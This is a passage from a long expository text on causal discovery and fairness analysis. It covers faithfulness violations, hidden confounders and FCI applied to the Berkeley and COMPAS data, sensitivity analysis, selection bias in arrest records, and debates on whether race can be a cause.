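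Strong effects can also produce weak correlations when they nearly cancel. Uhler and colleagues studied how often this happens. They call a system λ-strong-faithful if every partial correlation that d-separation does not force to zero is larger than λ in absolute value. They generated random graphs with ten variables and about two neighbours per variable, with arrow strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They also proved lower bounds for particular graph shapes, including one with a single cause, several mediators and a single outcome, which resembles a fairness study with no direct effect. The last column is calculated from their formula for this shape, with eight mediators.

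| λ | Records needed to detect a correlation of λ | Random graphs that fail | Minimum share that fails with eight mediators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,200 | Nearly all | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 117,000 | About 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 11.7 million | About 70% | 64% |

About 90% of these fairly simple systems contain at least one dependence that would take more than 100,000 records to detect reliably. Ruling out weak arrows helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, because dense graphs have more paths that can cancel each other out.

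These figures probably overstate the danger for any one question. A system fails if a single partial correlation is too small, and that correlation may have nothing to do with the protected attribute. Uniform strengths are also assumed for convenience rather than based on evidence about society. Still, PC has to get many tests right to return the correct graph, and given these results, it is unlikely to do so from a typical social dataset without further information.

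### No sample size is always enough

With unlimited data, PC finds the right answer for any given faithful system, which statisticians call pointwise consistency. Uniform consistency is stronger because it requires one sample size to be large enough for every system under consideration. Robins and colleagues proved more generally that no method can achieve uniform consistency under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions if there may be unmeasured confounders or if the time order is unknown. For any sample size, there is a faithful system with a large effect whose data look almost the same as data from a system with no effect.

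In one numerical example, a cause has a direct effect of 0.72 on an outcome, and a confounder influences the cause by 0.9 and the outcome by −0.8. The confounder contributes 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72, which cancels the direct effect and leaves the cause and outcome uncorrelated. Changing one of these numbers slightly makes the system faithful, but the resulting correlation is too small to detect.

The theorem covers score-based and Bayesian methods as well as independence tests. A Bayesian can reply that such near-cancellations are improbable and matter less as the sample grows. Robins and colleagues accept this for some prior beliefs but not others, so the disagreement is again about the fourth premise of the probability-zero argument.

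Uniform consistency is possible in randomised experiments. It is also possible in observational data if the time order is known, the records include every confounder, and the confounders have a limited number of categories.

### Columns that determine each other

Faithfulness also fails when one variable is an exact function of another, which is common in administrative data. The Adult dataset records education twice, as a category such as "Bachelors" and as a number from 1 to 16. The categories and numbers match one to one, so income is independent of the category given the number, and of the number given the category. PC therefore removes both edges to income, and education appears to have no direct effect on it.

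This error can spread to the protected attribute. Once education has lost its edges to sex and income, PC does not hold it fixed in later tests of those two variables. PC may then keep a direct edge from sex to income, even though education helps explain the association between them. Deleting one of the two columns solves the problem.

Other cases are harder to notice. The COMPAS data contain a risk score from 1 to 10 and a label of low, medium or high that depends only on the score. Suppose a judge considers only the label. The decision is then independent of the score given the label, so PC correctly removes the edge between the score and the decision. But the decision is also independent of the label given the score, because the score determines the label. PC therefore removes the edge between the label and the decision too, and finds no connection between the risk tool and the judge.

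Partial determinism can leave a conditional independence test with too few cases to compare. In the Adult dataset's family-role column, virtually all husbands are men and virtually all wives are women. Conditioning on that column makes it almost impossible to compare married men with married women, so a test of sex and income relies on people in other family roles.

Simulations rarely cover such cases. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for causal discovery from time series, varies how much paths cancel each other out but leaves deterministic relations for future work.

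### Weaker assumptions and their costs

Several methods replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes, 2006, posted online in 2012) introduces Conservative PC, which drops orientation-faithfulness. It leaves a triple undirected when some of its separating sets contain the middle variable and others don't, so it directs fewer edges than PC. It does not help in the training example, where the only separating set is empty.

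Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of unfaithfulness and robust causal inference*, also weakened adjacency-faithfulness. Their triangle-faithfulness assumption rules out cancellation only among three mutually adjacent variables. They proved that if this assumption holds and the true graph has no superfluous arrows, every other violation of faithfulness is in principle detectable from data. Spirtes and Zhang later built an algorithm on this result. It treats a removed edge as only "apparently" absent until further checks confirm its absence, and the number of graphs to check can double with each ambiguous triple. They say it is unclear whether their modifications make the results much more accurate in practice.

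An attribute, a mediator and an outcome form such a triangle when the attribute also affects the outcome directly. The training example violates even this weaker assumption, so no method can detect the cancellation from the data without further knowledge.

For each possible ordering of the variables, permutation-based search draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if they are dependent given everything else that precedes the later one. It then chooses the ordering that gives the fewest arrows. In the training example, the true order gives three arrows, but placing hiring before training gives two, so the search chooses the wrong graph. Ten variables have 3.6 million orderings, so practical versions of the search cannot try them all.

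If the order is already known, only one graph needs to be built. As Uhler and colleagues note, faithfulness is then unnecessary. The methods compare as follows on the two invented examples, assuming perfect tests:

| Method | Interview training | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| PC or conservative PC | No direct effect of group | No direct effect of gender |
| Ordering with the fewest arrows | No direct effect of group | Three tied graphs, one of them correct |
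| LD3 | Correct | No direct effect of gender |
| Known time order | Correct | Correct |

*Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues, 2025) introduces LD3, which looks only for direct causes of the outcome and assumes that the outcome doesn't affect any other recorded variable. LD3 formally requires faithfulness, but it still finds the direct effect in the training example because it tests the protected attribute while holding the relevant mediators fixed. It misses the direct effect in the startup example because it first discards age, which is independent of both gender and hiring.

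Tiers alone do not give PC the same protection as a known order, because PC would still remove the edge between group and hiring in its first round of tests, before it uses the tiers to direct any edges. To avoid this, the analyst has to test that edge with all the earlier variables held fixed. This test requires a complete order and a record of every confounder, and if there are many earlier variables, each subgroup will contain few people.

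Recent work has also tried to recover joint effects like the startup's. Hourican and Quax (2026), in *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness*, changed two stages at which a discovery algorithm removes edges. In one simulation with 10,000 records, the two changes together recovered both causes in all 20 samples, and neither change alone did so in any. The combined changes also added false edges, and PC did better on an ordinary chain. A second method, which keeps every graph compatible with a weaker assumption, finished none of its 400 searches with 12 or 20 variables before the study's cutoff.

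In *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, Zhao (2026) studies how a weak edge affects the estimated effect in linear Gaussian systems, under a strengthened form of triangle-faithfulness. An honest interval contains the true effect at the stated rate for every system in the class, including nearly unfaithful ones. If the effect can still be determined without the weak edge, an honest interval is longer than one based on the true graph by at most a constant factor. Otherwise, it may not shrink at all as the sample grows, because it has to cover the effects under two different graphs and every value between them.

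Reporting a separate interval for each candidate graph avoids this. In the loan example, an analyst who could not tell whether employment was a mediator or a confounder would report one narrow interval around 0.26 and another around 0.10, instead of a single interval that covers both.

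## Unmeasured causes and selected records

PC and GES both assume causal sufficiency, which means that every common cause of two variables in the data is also in the data. A missing common cause does harm because these algorithms can represent the association it creates only with arrows among the recorded variables. Unrecorded causes of a single variable are harmless. For example, if a loan officer's mood affects decisions but no other variable in the data, it only adds noise.

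Social data rarely meet the assumption. A family's wealth influences its children's schooling, where they live and whether they can repay a loan, but few loan files include it. Neighbourhood influences both schooling and contact with the police. Earlier discrimination can affect a person's job, savings and address at once. *Causal Humility* lists earlier discrimination, institutional exclusion and unequal access to resources among the processes that may be missing from the data. The Adult dataset does not record parents' income or where in the country a person lives, and the COMPAS data used in fairness studies include neither income nor neighbourhood.

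### Berkeley with a hidden cause

In Kruskal's example, an applicant's state of residence might have influenced both their choice of department and the committee's decision. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to two departments, and half of each sex are Californian. Both departments ignore gender and admit 60% of Californians and 20% of everyone else.

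| Department | Applicants | Californians | Others | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Men | 200 | 50 | 130 of 250 (52%) |
| History | Women | 450 | 300 | 330 of 750 (44%) |
| Engineering | Men | 300 | 450 | 270 of 750 (36%) |
| Engineering | Women | 50 | 200 | 70 of 250 (28%) |

Women's admission rate is 8 points lower than men's in each department, although neither committee considered gender. In both departments, the share of Californians is 20 points higher among the men than among the women, and being Californian raises the chance of admission by 40 points, which accounts for the whole gap (0.2 × 40 = 8). An analyst without data on residence would report a direct effect of gender of −8 points, which is beyond the 5-point limit that Zhang, Wu and Wu use.

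A hidden cause can also conceal discrimination. Suppose the same people apply to the same departments, but the committees admit 60% of applicants from elsewhere and 20% of Californians. Women's admission rate would then be 8 points higher than men's in each department. If the committees also cut every woman's chance by 8 points, men and women would have equal rates within each department, 28% in history and 44% in engineering. Overall, 40% of men and 32% of women would get in. The analyst would attribute this gap entirely to women's choice of department, although the 8-point cut caused all of it.

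*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a more familiar version of this problem. If a department advertised itself in a way that discouraged women from applying, equal admission rates might be a sign of discrimination, partly because the women who applied anyway may have been unusually well qualified.

How much can the real Berkeley records show if such causes are possible? Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, allow any hidden cause of department and admission, such as residence or technical skill. They assume that nothing hidden influences both gender and either of the other two variables, and that there is no selection. They then bound the effect that gender would have on admission if everyone applied to a given department d:

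- Lower bound: P(admitted, d | woman) + P(rejected, d | man) − 1
- Upper bound: 1 − P(rejected, d | woman) − P(admitted, d | man)

For department C, which has the narrowest bounds of the six, the effect of being a woman on admission lies between −81 and +74 percentage points. The bounds are so wide because 68% of the women and 88% of the men applied to other departments, and nobody knows whether department C would have admitted them.

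Bhadane and colleagues also derive a test for whether the data are compatible with no direct effect. The Berkeley data pass, as do all of a million random draws from the range of probabilities that the data support. The researchers conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

That conclusion is right, but the test could not have reached any other. The data fail the test only if, for some department, two probabilities add up to more than 1: the higher of the two sexes' chances of applying there and being admitted, and the higher of their chances of applying there and being rejected. If Berkeley had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the largest sum would have been only 0.44. An innocent explanation of that result would require a hidden trait that led every man to a department that would accept him and every woman to one that would reject her. This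 is implausible, but a method that puts no limit on hidden causes cannot exclude it.

### FCI and its edge marks

Hidden causes sometimes leave a recognisable pattern of independences. The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference), which Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed from PC, looks for these patterns. It still needs faithfulness, but it does not need causal sufficiency. It works as follows:

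1. Find the edges as PC does, and put a circle at both ends of each.
2. For every unshielded triple whose middle variable is not in the recorded separating set, put arrowheads at the middle variable.
3. Test the remaining pairs again with larger sets, which may include variables that are not neighbours of either. Hidden causes can make these extra tests necessary. If they remove an edge, reset the marks and repeat step 2.
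4. Apply a list of rules, similar to Meek's, that replace circles with arrowheads or tails.

Binkytė and colleagues' outline of FCI omits step 3, without which the graph can keep false edges. FCI produces a partial ancestral graph (PAG), in which the mark at each end of an edge shows whether the variable there causes the variable at the other end. An arrowhead means it does not, a tail (a plain line end) means it does, and a circle means the data fit either.

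| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y. They may also have a hidden common cause. |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other. They have a hidden common cause. |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X. X causes Y, or they have a hidden common cause, or both. |
| X o–o Y | X may cause Y, or Y may cause X, and they may have a hidden common cause with or without either. |
| X — Y | Both influence who is in the records. This edge appears only if the analyst allows for selection. |

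FCI recovers the correct graph from the first invented table. Gender and admission are independent overall, since 40% of each sex was admitted, so FCI removes the edge between them. Department is not in the separating set, so FCI orients the remaining edges as gender o→ department ←o admission. An admission decision cannot cause an earlier choice of department, so the second edge must be department ↔ admission. The graph therefore shows a hidden common cause of department and admission, and no effect of gender on the decision. PC would return gender → department ← admission, which means that the decision causes the choice of department.

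In the version with concealed discrimination, FCI wrongly removes the edge between gender and admission, as PC would. The equal admission rates within departments come from an exact cancellation, which violates faithfulness.

FCI is also less useful when departments differ in how hard they are to get into, as at Berkeley. Gender then influences admission through department, so the two are dependent overall. If residence is a hidden cause of both department and admission, they are also dependent within departments. FCI therefore keeps the edge between gender and admission even if the committees ignored gender. If an analyst adds the assumption that no measured or hidden variable causes gender, the edge becomes gender → admission. In a PAG, this arrow means only that gender influences admission by some route, which could run entirely through department. Someone used to ordinary causal graphs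 would probably read it as direct discrimination.

On the real Berkeley counts, FCI's result again depends on the threshold, because the p-value for the dependence between gender and admission within departments is 0.0028. At 0.01, FCI keeps all three edges with a circle at every end, which allows for Kruskal's hidden cause, residence. At 0.001, it removes the edge between gender and admission, and the time order then gives department → admission. Under faithfulness, this second result excludes residence as a shared cause of department and admission, because such a cause would have left gender and admission dependent within departments.

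### Hidden causes in the COMPAS data

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, published in October 2025, combined FCI with bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They applied the method to COMPAS scores, with every variable reduced to two values:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Race | African-American, or any other |
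| Age | Over 30, or under 30 |
| Sex | Male or female |
| Prior offences | More than 2, or fewer |
| Charge | Felony or misdemeanour |
| Risk score | Above 5, or 5 and below |

They first ran FCI, then narrowed down the result using background knowledge. They ruled out arrows between race, sex and age, arrows from the charge or prior offences to any of these, and arrows from the charge to prior offences, because those came earlier. They allowed two-headed edges wherever possible. This left one graph, in which age influences the score both directly and through the criminal record, while sex influences it only through the record. In this graph, race does not influence the score, and the two are associated only through hidden common causes.

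Even with a known graph, the data do not determine these effects if there are hidden causes. The algorithm therefore draws thousands of complete models that fit the records. Each model specifies how common every value of the hidden causes is and how every measured variable responds to its causes. Rho and colleagues prove that when the measured variables are categorical, a hidden variable with a limited number of values can represent hidden causes of any kind. For the race analysis, 17 values are enough. The algorithm calculates each effect in 4,000 of these models and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

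The results for people in the first-named group (African-American, over 30 or male) are as follows, in percentage points:

| Attribute | Gap in high scores | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +25.4 | 0 | 0 | +23.5 to +27.7 |
| Age | −20.2 | +3.3 to +45.1 (change from over to under 30) | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to +31.6 |
| Sex | +6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to +16.6 | −12.8 to +15.2 |

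Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, meaning that a defendant's score would have been the same if their race had been different. They also conclude that there is a large spurious effect of race and that being over 30 directly lowers the score. They found the results for sex inconclusive.

The findings on race come almost entirely from the graph. It has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by definition, and the spurious effect must equal the observed gap of 25.4 points. The interval around that estimate reflects only sampling noise. The findings therefore depend on the assumption that race has no influence on a defendant's criminal record. Rho and colleagues illustrate their fairness measures with the example of a judge who treats the same act more strictly because of the defendant's race,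 but their final graph has no path through which such an influence could reach the score.

They still consider the spurious effect potentially harmful, because if the hidden cause is something like postcode, an algorithm could infer it from other information and use it against Black defendants. They also warn that a different discovery algorithm might produce a different graph.

The result for age is less clear than the summary suggests. The main text gives a direct effect of between −23.5 and +0.1 points for the change from under to over 30, a range that just includes zero. But the path-specific effect along the same arrow, which the paper describes as the direct effect averaged over everyone, is between −0.4 and +9.8 points, a mostly positive range.

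If several graphs are consistent with the background knowledge, the algorithm pools their models with equal weight before it takes the middle 95%. This can hide disagreement between graphs. With 50 graphs, each supplies 2% of the models, so the interval could leave out every value that one of them implies. Reporting an interval for each graph would be safer.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

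Bounds that allow any hidden cause are often too wide to use, and assuming that there are none is usually wrong. Sensitivity analysis takes a middle course, and asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the verdict. An early example is Jerome Cornfield's work in the 1950s on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, describe the usual steps:

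1. Assume a particular strength for the hidden cause.
2. Estimate the effect with that strength held fixed.
3. Repeat for other strengths, until the estimate is no longer distinguishable from zero.
4. Ask experts whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

In the simplest case, one can do this by hand. If a hidden trait raises everyone's chance of admission by the same amount, the gap it creates between two groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in how common the trait is in each group. In Berkeley's department A, the admission rate for women was 20.3 percentage points higher than for men. A trait that raised the chance of admission by 40 points could explain this only if it were 51 points more common among the women who applied there than among the men, for example 80% against 29%. We cannot tell from the data whether exceptional qualifications differed that much between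 the two groups, but someone who knew the department might have a view.

In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) studied who received Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, using a US database of 18.4 million patients. They wanted to compare treatment rates among patients who would have died without the drug. Nobody can observe this group directly, so the researchers estimated the risk of death from records made before the drug was available. Such estimates can limit the possible treatment rates even without assumptions about hidden causes. For example, if 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and 50 receive the drug, at least 40 of those 50 must be among the 90, so between 44% and 56% of the 90 are treated. In the real data, deaths were so rare that the same reasoning gave no useful limits.

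They therefore added a parameter γ, which limits how much doctors' unrecorded knowledge could affect treatment. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment rates of those who would and would not have died can differ by a factor of at most γ. A γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding. Black patients had lower treatment rates than white patients for any γ up to 1.11, and lower rates than Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21. For comparison, having diabetes changed the predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09.

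Byun and colleagues conclude that only a hidden factor more influential than diabetes could explain the gaps. This is true on their measure, but the required strength of 1.11 is only slightly above the 1.09 for diabetes, the only benchmark they report. If doctors responded more strongly to something missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looked, than to diabetes, that might explain the gap between Black and white patients.

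Kilbertus and colleagues studied predictions instead of decisions. A common way to make a prediction counterfactually fair is to remove the part of each input that race predicts and use only the remainder. In their first example, the model predicts law students' first-year averages from their earlier grades and admission test scores. The method assumes that the two remainders are independent. If a hidden cause, such as the quality of a student's school, influences both grades and test scores, the remainders are correlated, and the prediction can still depend on race.

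They fitted a second model with a chosen correlation between the remainders and used it to calculate what each student's grades and scores would have been with a different race. They then put these values into the original predictor and measured unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction. Unfairness rose quickly at low correlations, was roughly flat between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that small errors in the model caused the initial jump and unstable calculations caused the final rise. The pattern was similar in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, with race as the protected attribute and health as the outcome.

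In both datasets, the supposedly fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than ordinary predictors at every level of confounding. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the ordinary predictors were scored by the squared distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's, not by how much their predictions change when a person's race changes.

Their method also covers only hidden causes that influence two of the inputs, not causes related to race itself. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow hidden causes that link the protected attribute to the outcome, to the mediators or to the measured confounders. They derive bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects for a given strength of confounding, and then train a predictor to keep even the worst case close to zero. On simulated data with a hidden cause of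 the attribute and the outcome, the average bounds over five training runs were:

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there are no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The ordinary predictor's bounds exclude zero, so it is unfair even with hidden confounding of the assumed strength. Training a predictor on the assumption that there are no hidden causes removed most of the indirect effect but left a direct effect of about 0.05. But the bounds for that predictor varied by about 0.05 from run to run, so five runs give only a rough estimate of how much the worst-case training adds. Schröder and colleagues also predicted sentence lengths for drug offenders from a US survey of prisoners. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white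 offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both groups.

Both methods take the arrows between measured variables as given and vary only the hidden causes. If a discovered graph has one of these arrows reversed, the analysis can seem robust and still be wrong.

### Records that include only some people

False associations can come from selection as well as hidden causes. Selection creates them when the variables under study influence who is in the records. Being in the records is then a collider in the causal graph, and every analysis of the records holds it fixed.

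Arrest records are an important case. Suppose two groups each commit 1,000 offences, half of them serious. Serious offences lead to arrest 80% of the time in both groups. Minor ones lead to arrest 40% of the time in one group, which is heavily policed, and 20% in the other.

| | Heavily policed group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for serious offences | 400 | 400 |
| Arrests for minor offences | 200 | 100 |
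| Serious share of arrests | 67% | 80% |

Group has no influence on how serious an offence is, but the two are associated in the arrest records. A larger sample would only make the association more certain. PC would join them with an edge. An analyst who put group in the first tier would get an arrow from group to seriousness, as if belonging to the heavily policed group made people's offences less serious.

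This can hide discrimination at the next stage. Suppose a judge detains 60% of people arrested for serious offences and 20% of those arrested for minor ones, whatever their group. The judge would then detain 47% of the heavily policed group and 52% of the other. If the data did not record seriousness, the heavily policed group would seem to be treated leniently, and a judge who was 5 points harsher towards them would seem even-handed. In 2020, Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo made a similar argument about police violence. If officers stop members of a minority on weaker grounds, comparing how often they use force against the people they stop from each group can understate the bias.

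Police records can also mislead if they leave out the district. *Evidence for Police Discrimination* points out that a city's police could stop minority and other residents at the same overall rate while stopping minority residents more often in every district. This is Simpson's paradox again, and whether to compare rates within districts depends on the causal graph, as with departments at Berkeley.

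Selecting on arrest creates an association between group and seriousness only when the ratio between the groups' arrest rates depends on seriousness. Suppose half the offences in each group are serious, and the police make arrests for 80% of serious offences and 40% of minor ones in one group, but 40% and 20% in the other. The arrest rate is twice as high in the first group for both types of offence, so serious offences make up 67% of arrests in both groups.

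The same condition applies to the edge between race and age that Binkytė and colleagues found in the COMPAS data. Selection could produce it if the racial difference in arrest rates were larger among young people than among older ones. Population history could also produce it, since Black Americans are younger on average than white Americans. Comparing the defendants with the residents of Broward County could help distinguish these explanations. If race and age are associated just as strongly among residents, selection isn't needed to explain the edge.

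In a PAG, selection would appear as race — age and population history as race ↔ age. Neither edge makes age a mediator, so the effect of race should be estimated among people of the same age. In Rho and colleagues' data, high scores are 20 percentage points more common among defendants under 30. If Black defendants were 15 points more likely to be under 30, age would account for about 3 points of the racial gap, and an analyst who drew race → age instead would wrongly count those points as an effect of race. Rho and colleagues ruled out this arrow, but their models include only hidden causes, not selection.

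In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reported selection bias in 85% of the 14 common fairness datasets they examined (though 85% fits 11 out of 13 better than any number out of 14). Lenders, for example, have repayment records only for people they approved. The Adult dataset includes only people who worked and had some income, so it leaves out married women without paid jobs. This probably explains much of the implausible effect of sex on marital status in the studies by Zhang, Wu and Wu.

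Fawkes and colleagues also calculated how far such problems could distort standard measures of fairness. In one test, they trained a predictor on Adult to have equal error rates for both groups. If 5% of the outcome labels were wrong and 5% of the population were missing, the true difference in error rates could be as large as the measure allows. This is a worst case, and real errors would probably cause less distortion. Comparisons of how often each group gets a favourable prediction were more robust, because they don't depend on the recorded outcome.

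If the chance of selection is known, weighting can correct for the selection. In the arrest example, each arrest for a serious offence would count 1.25 times, and each arrest for a minor offence would count 2.5 times in the heavily policed group and 5 times in the other. This restores the 500 serious and 500 minor offences in each group. But the weights depend on how many offences did not lead to arrest, which arrest records do not show.

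The analyst also has to decide which population the records should represent. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm that "women candidates know not to apply to" because of its history. If the firm hires male and female applicants at equal rates, no algorithm could find anything wrong in its files. Detecting the problem would require data on everyone in the area qualified for the job, including the women who never applied.

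## What race, sex and the recorded outcome stand for

Even if the records included every confounder and left nobody out, an arrow from race to an outcome would need interpreting, because a column headed "race" might refer to ancestry, appearance, social position or the category a police officer chose. Outcome columns can be just as ambiguous. Re-arrest, for instance, depends on what the police did as well as what the person did.

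### The argument that race is not a cause

Some statisticians deny that race or sex can cause anything. The standard argument comes from Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The effect of a cause on a person is the difference between what would happen to that person with it and without it.
2. A cause must therefore be something that the same person could, at least in principle, either receive or not receive, like a treatment in an experiment.
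3. Race and sex are attributes, and a person whose race or sex changed would no longer be the same unit of study.
4. Race and sex are therefore not causes, and statements about their effects only describe associations.

In *Causation and Manipulation*, Greiner traces this view's motto, "no causation without manipulation", to Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin. The manipulation only has to be conceivable, not practical or ethical. In Holland's example, "she did well on the exam because her teacher coached her" is a causal statement, but "because she is a woman" means only that women did better than men in some sense.

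The second premise rules out much more than race and sex as causes. Holland also denies that a pupil's scholastic achievement can cause a choice of secondary school, and finds it unclear whether voluntary activities such as studying can be causes. Arrows from marital status or working hours in a graph of the Adult data would also be doubtful by this standard. The economist James Heckman objected that Holland had confused a practical problem with a theoretical one, since an effect can be well defined even if nobody can measure it.

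Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the idea of two people who are identical except for race, but agrees that practical limits are irrelevant. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy goes around New York made up as a white man. Social constructivists hold that slavery, segregation and immigration law, among other things, created today's racial categories, and that race consists of social relations and meanings, not a bodily trait. If so, holding everything else fixed removes most of what race is and leaves only a sign of it, such as skin colour. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking for the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay while holding history, institutions and language fixed.

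Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They ask under which theory of race the claim "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan" could make sense. Racial sceptics think races do not exist, so they have no race to vary. Constructivists think race exists as part of a social hierarchy, and arguably cannot vary it separately from that hierarchy. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the remaining view, that race is a biological attribute, as scientifically outdated.

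The argument from constructivism needs a further claim, that race partly consists of the other variables in the graph. Social construction alone is not enough, because citizenship is also socially constructed, and one can still sensibly ask whether a bank would have approved the same applicant with a different citizenship.

### Causing and constituting

A cause is separate from its effect and comes before it, as when a rock hits a window and the window then breaks. A constituent, by contrast, is part of what makes something what it is. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule, which exists as soon as the atoms are bonded in the right way.

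In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this distinction to social categories, starting with religion. Belief in the Pope's infallibility is arguably part of what Catholicism is, rather than a cause or effect of it. They argue that sex, as a social category, is likewise partly made up of facts such as the fact that people regard mathematics as a male subject.

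Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the resulting argument in order to reject it:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes others to treat them worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, meaning that one can intervene on it without also intervening on any other variable.
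3. Race partly consists of other variables, such as names and schooling, so it is not modular.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The Berkeley graph shows why modularity matters. It contains two mechanisms, one that determines the department from gender and one that determines admission from gender and department. Calculating the natural direct effect involves changing the first and keeping the second fixed. But if women had always applied to the same departments as men, people might not have thought of mathematics as a male subject, and the committees might have judged women differently. The second mechanism would then have changed too, and the direct effect of +7.1 points would combine admission rates from one society with applications from another. Path-specific effects have the same weakness because, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out, calculating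 them still involves switching race at the top of the graph and tracing the consequences down.

This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Changing the department on one woman's application would not alter what anybody thinks of mathematics, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are easy to imagine. If the direct effect is an average of many such changes, each made on its own, the committees' behaviour can stay fixed. But the assumption of separate mechanisms is hard to defend when predicting what would happen if all women chose departments as men do.

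Constitutive relations can also mislead a discovery algorithm. They produce associations that an independence test cannot distinguish from causal ones, so PC would join the two variables with an edge even though neither direction is right. In Adult, for example, being a husband is partly a matter of being a man, so an arrow from sex to family role is hardly a causal finding. Because the data cannot reveal this kind of mistake, the analyst has to decide beforehand which columns describe separate things.

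### Replies

The most common reply is to study the effect of perceived race. In 2011, Greiner and Rubin proposed treating the decision-maker as the unit and the race that the decision-maker perceives as the treatment. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), who criticize this view, call it the predominant one in causal inference.

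Audit studies work this way. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés with randomly assigned names. White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, and a better résumé increased callbacks more for white-sounding names. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) explains that Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names using birth certificates and a survey. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American, because the people surveyed did not perceive them that way.

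Kohler-Hausmann objects that an employer may interpret the same degree or job differently depending on the applicant's race, so the two résumés in an audit study differ in more than race. This objection barely weakens the studies as evidence of discrimination. If employers think less of a degree when a Black applicant holds it, most people would call that discrimination, and the callback rates would include its effect. Kohler-Hausmann also accepts audit studies as evidence of discrimination, but her reason is that they reflect a shared moral conviction about how employers should treat people with those credentials.

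A more serious limitation of perceived race is that it covers only what happens after the decision-maker learns the applicant's race. Any earlier discrimination, such as in schooling, is taken as given. Weinberger points out that perceived race therefore cannot simply replace race in a causal graph. If race influences hiring both directly and through qualifications, the employer's perception can explain the direct path, but it did not cause the qualifications.

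Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) proposed that race is a "bundle of sticks", a composite of many elements. Some elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, can change, and a study can measure their effects one at a time. Kohler-Hausmann replies that an element may not keep its effect once it is separated from the rest. Weinberger thinks the proposal also fails to explain the design of audit studies, in which a name matters because it signals race, not because it is part of race.

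On Weinberger's account, these studies change a signal to what it would have been if the person's race had been different. Similarly, nobody can turn a forged painting into an original to measure how much more buyers pay for authenticity, but one can label an original as a forgery and see what they offer. The value of authenticity is a social construct, yet a painting's authenticity is different from its label. An odd consequence of this account, which Weinberger acknowledges may be controversial, is that a white applicant whom an employer rejected after mistaking them for Black would not count as a victim of racial discrimination.

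Signals can also vary without an experimenter. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity in daylight would be evidence of discrimination. Analysts working with existing records could look for similar cases where the signal is hidden, and would learn more from them than from another column of personal characteristics.

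Mossé and colleagues keep race itself as the cause, but leave its constituents out of the graph. They compare race to colour. If a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object, it is correct to say that it did so because the object was red, and also because it was crimson. But red and crimson belong in separate models, and the model with red summarises the one with crimson. Race similarly summarises a person's appearance, ancestry and social position, so changing someone's race means changing enough of these details to change the summary.

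This approach answers the objection of incoherence, but it requires that different ways of making the change have roughly the same effect on the outcome. That is doubtful for race, since a lender might react differently to a changed name than to a changed neighbourhood. The approach is also awkward for causal discovery, which puts every column in the same graph. If neighbourhood partly constitutes race, the graph should not include both.

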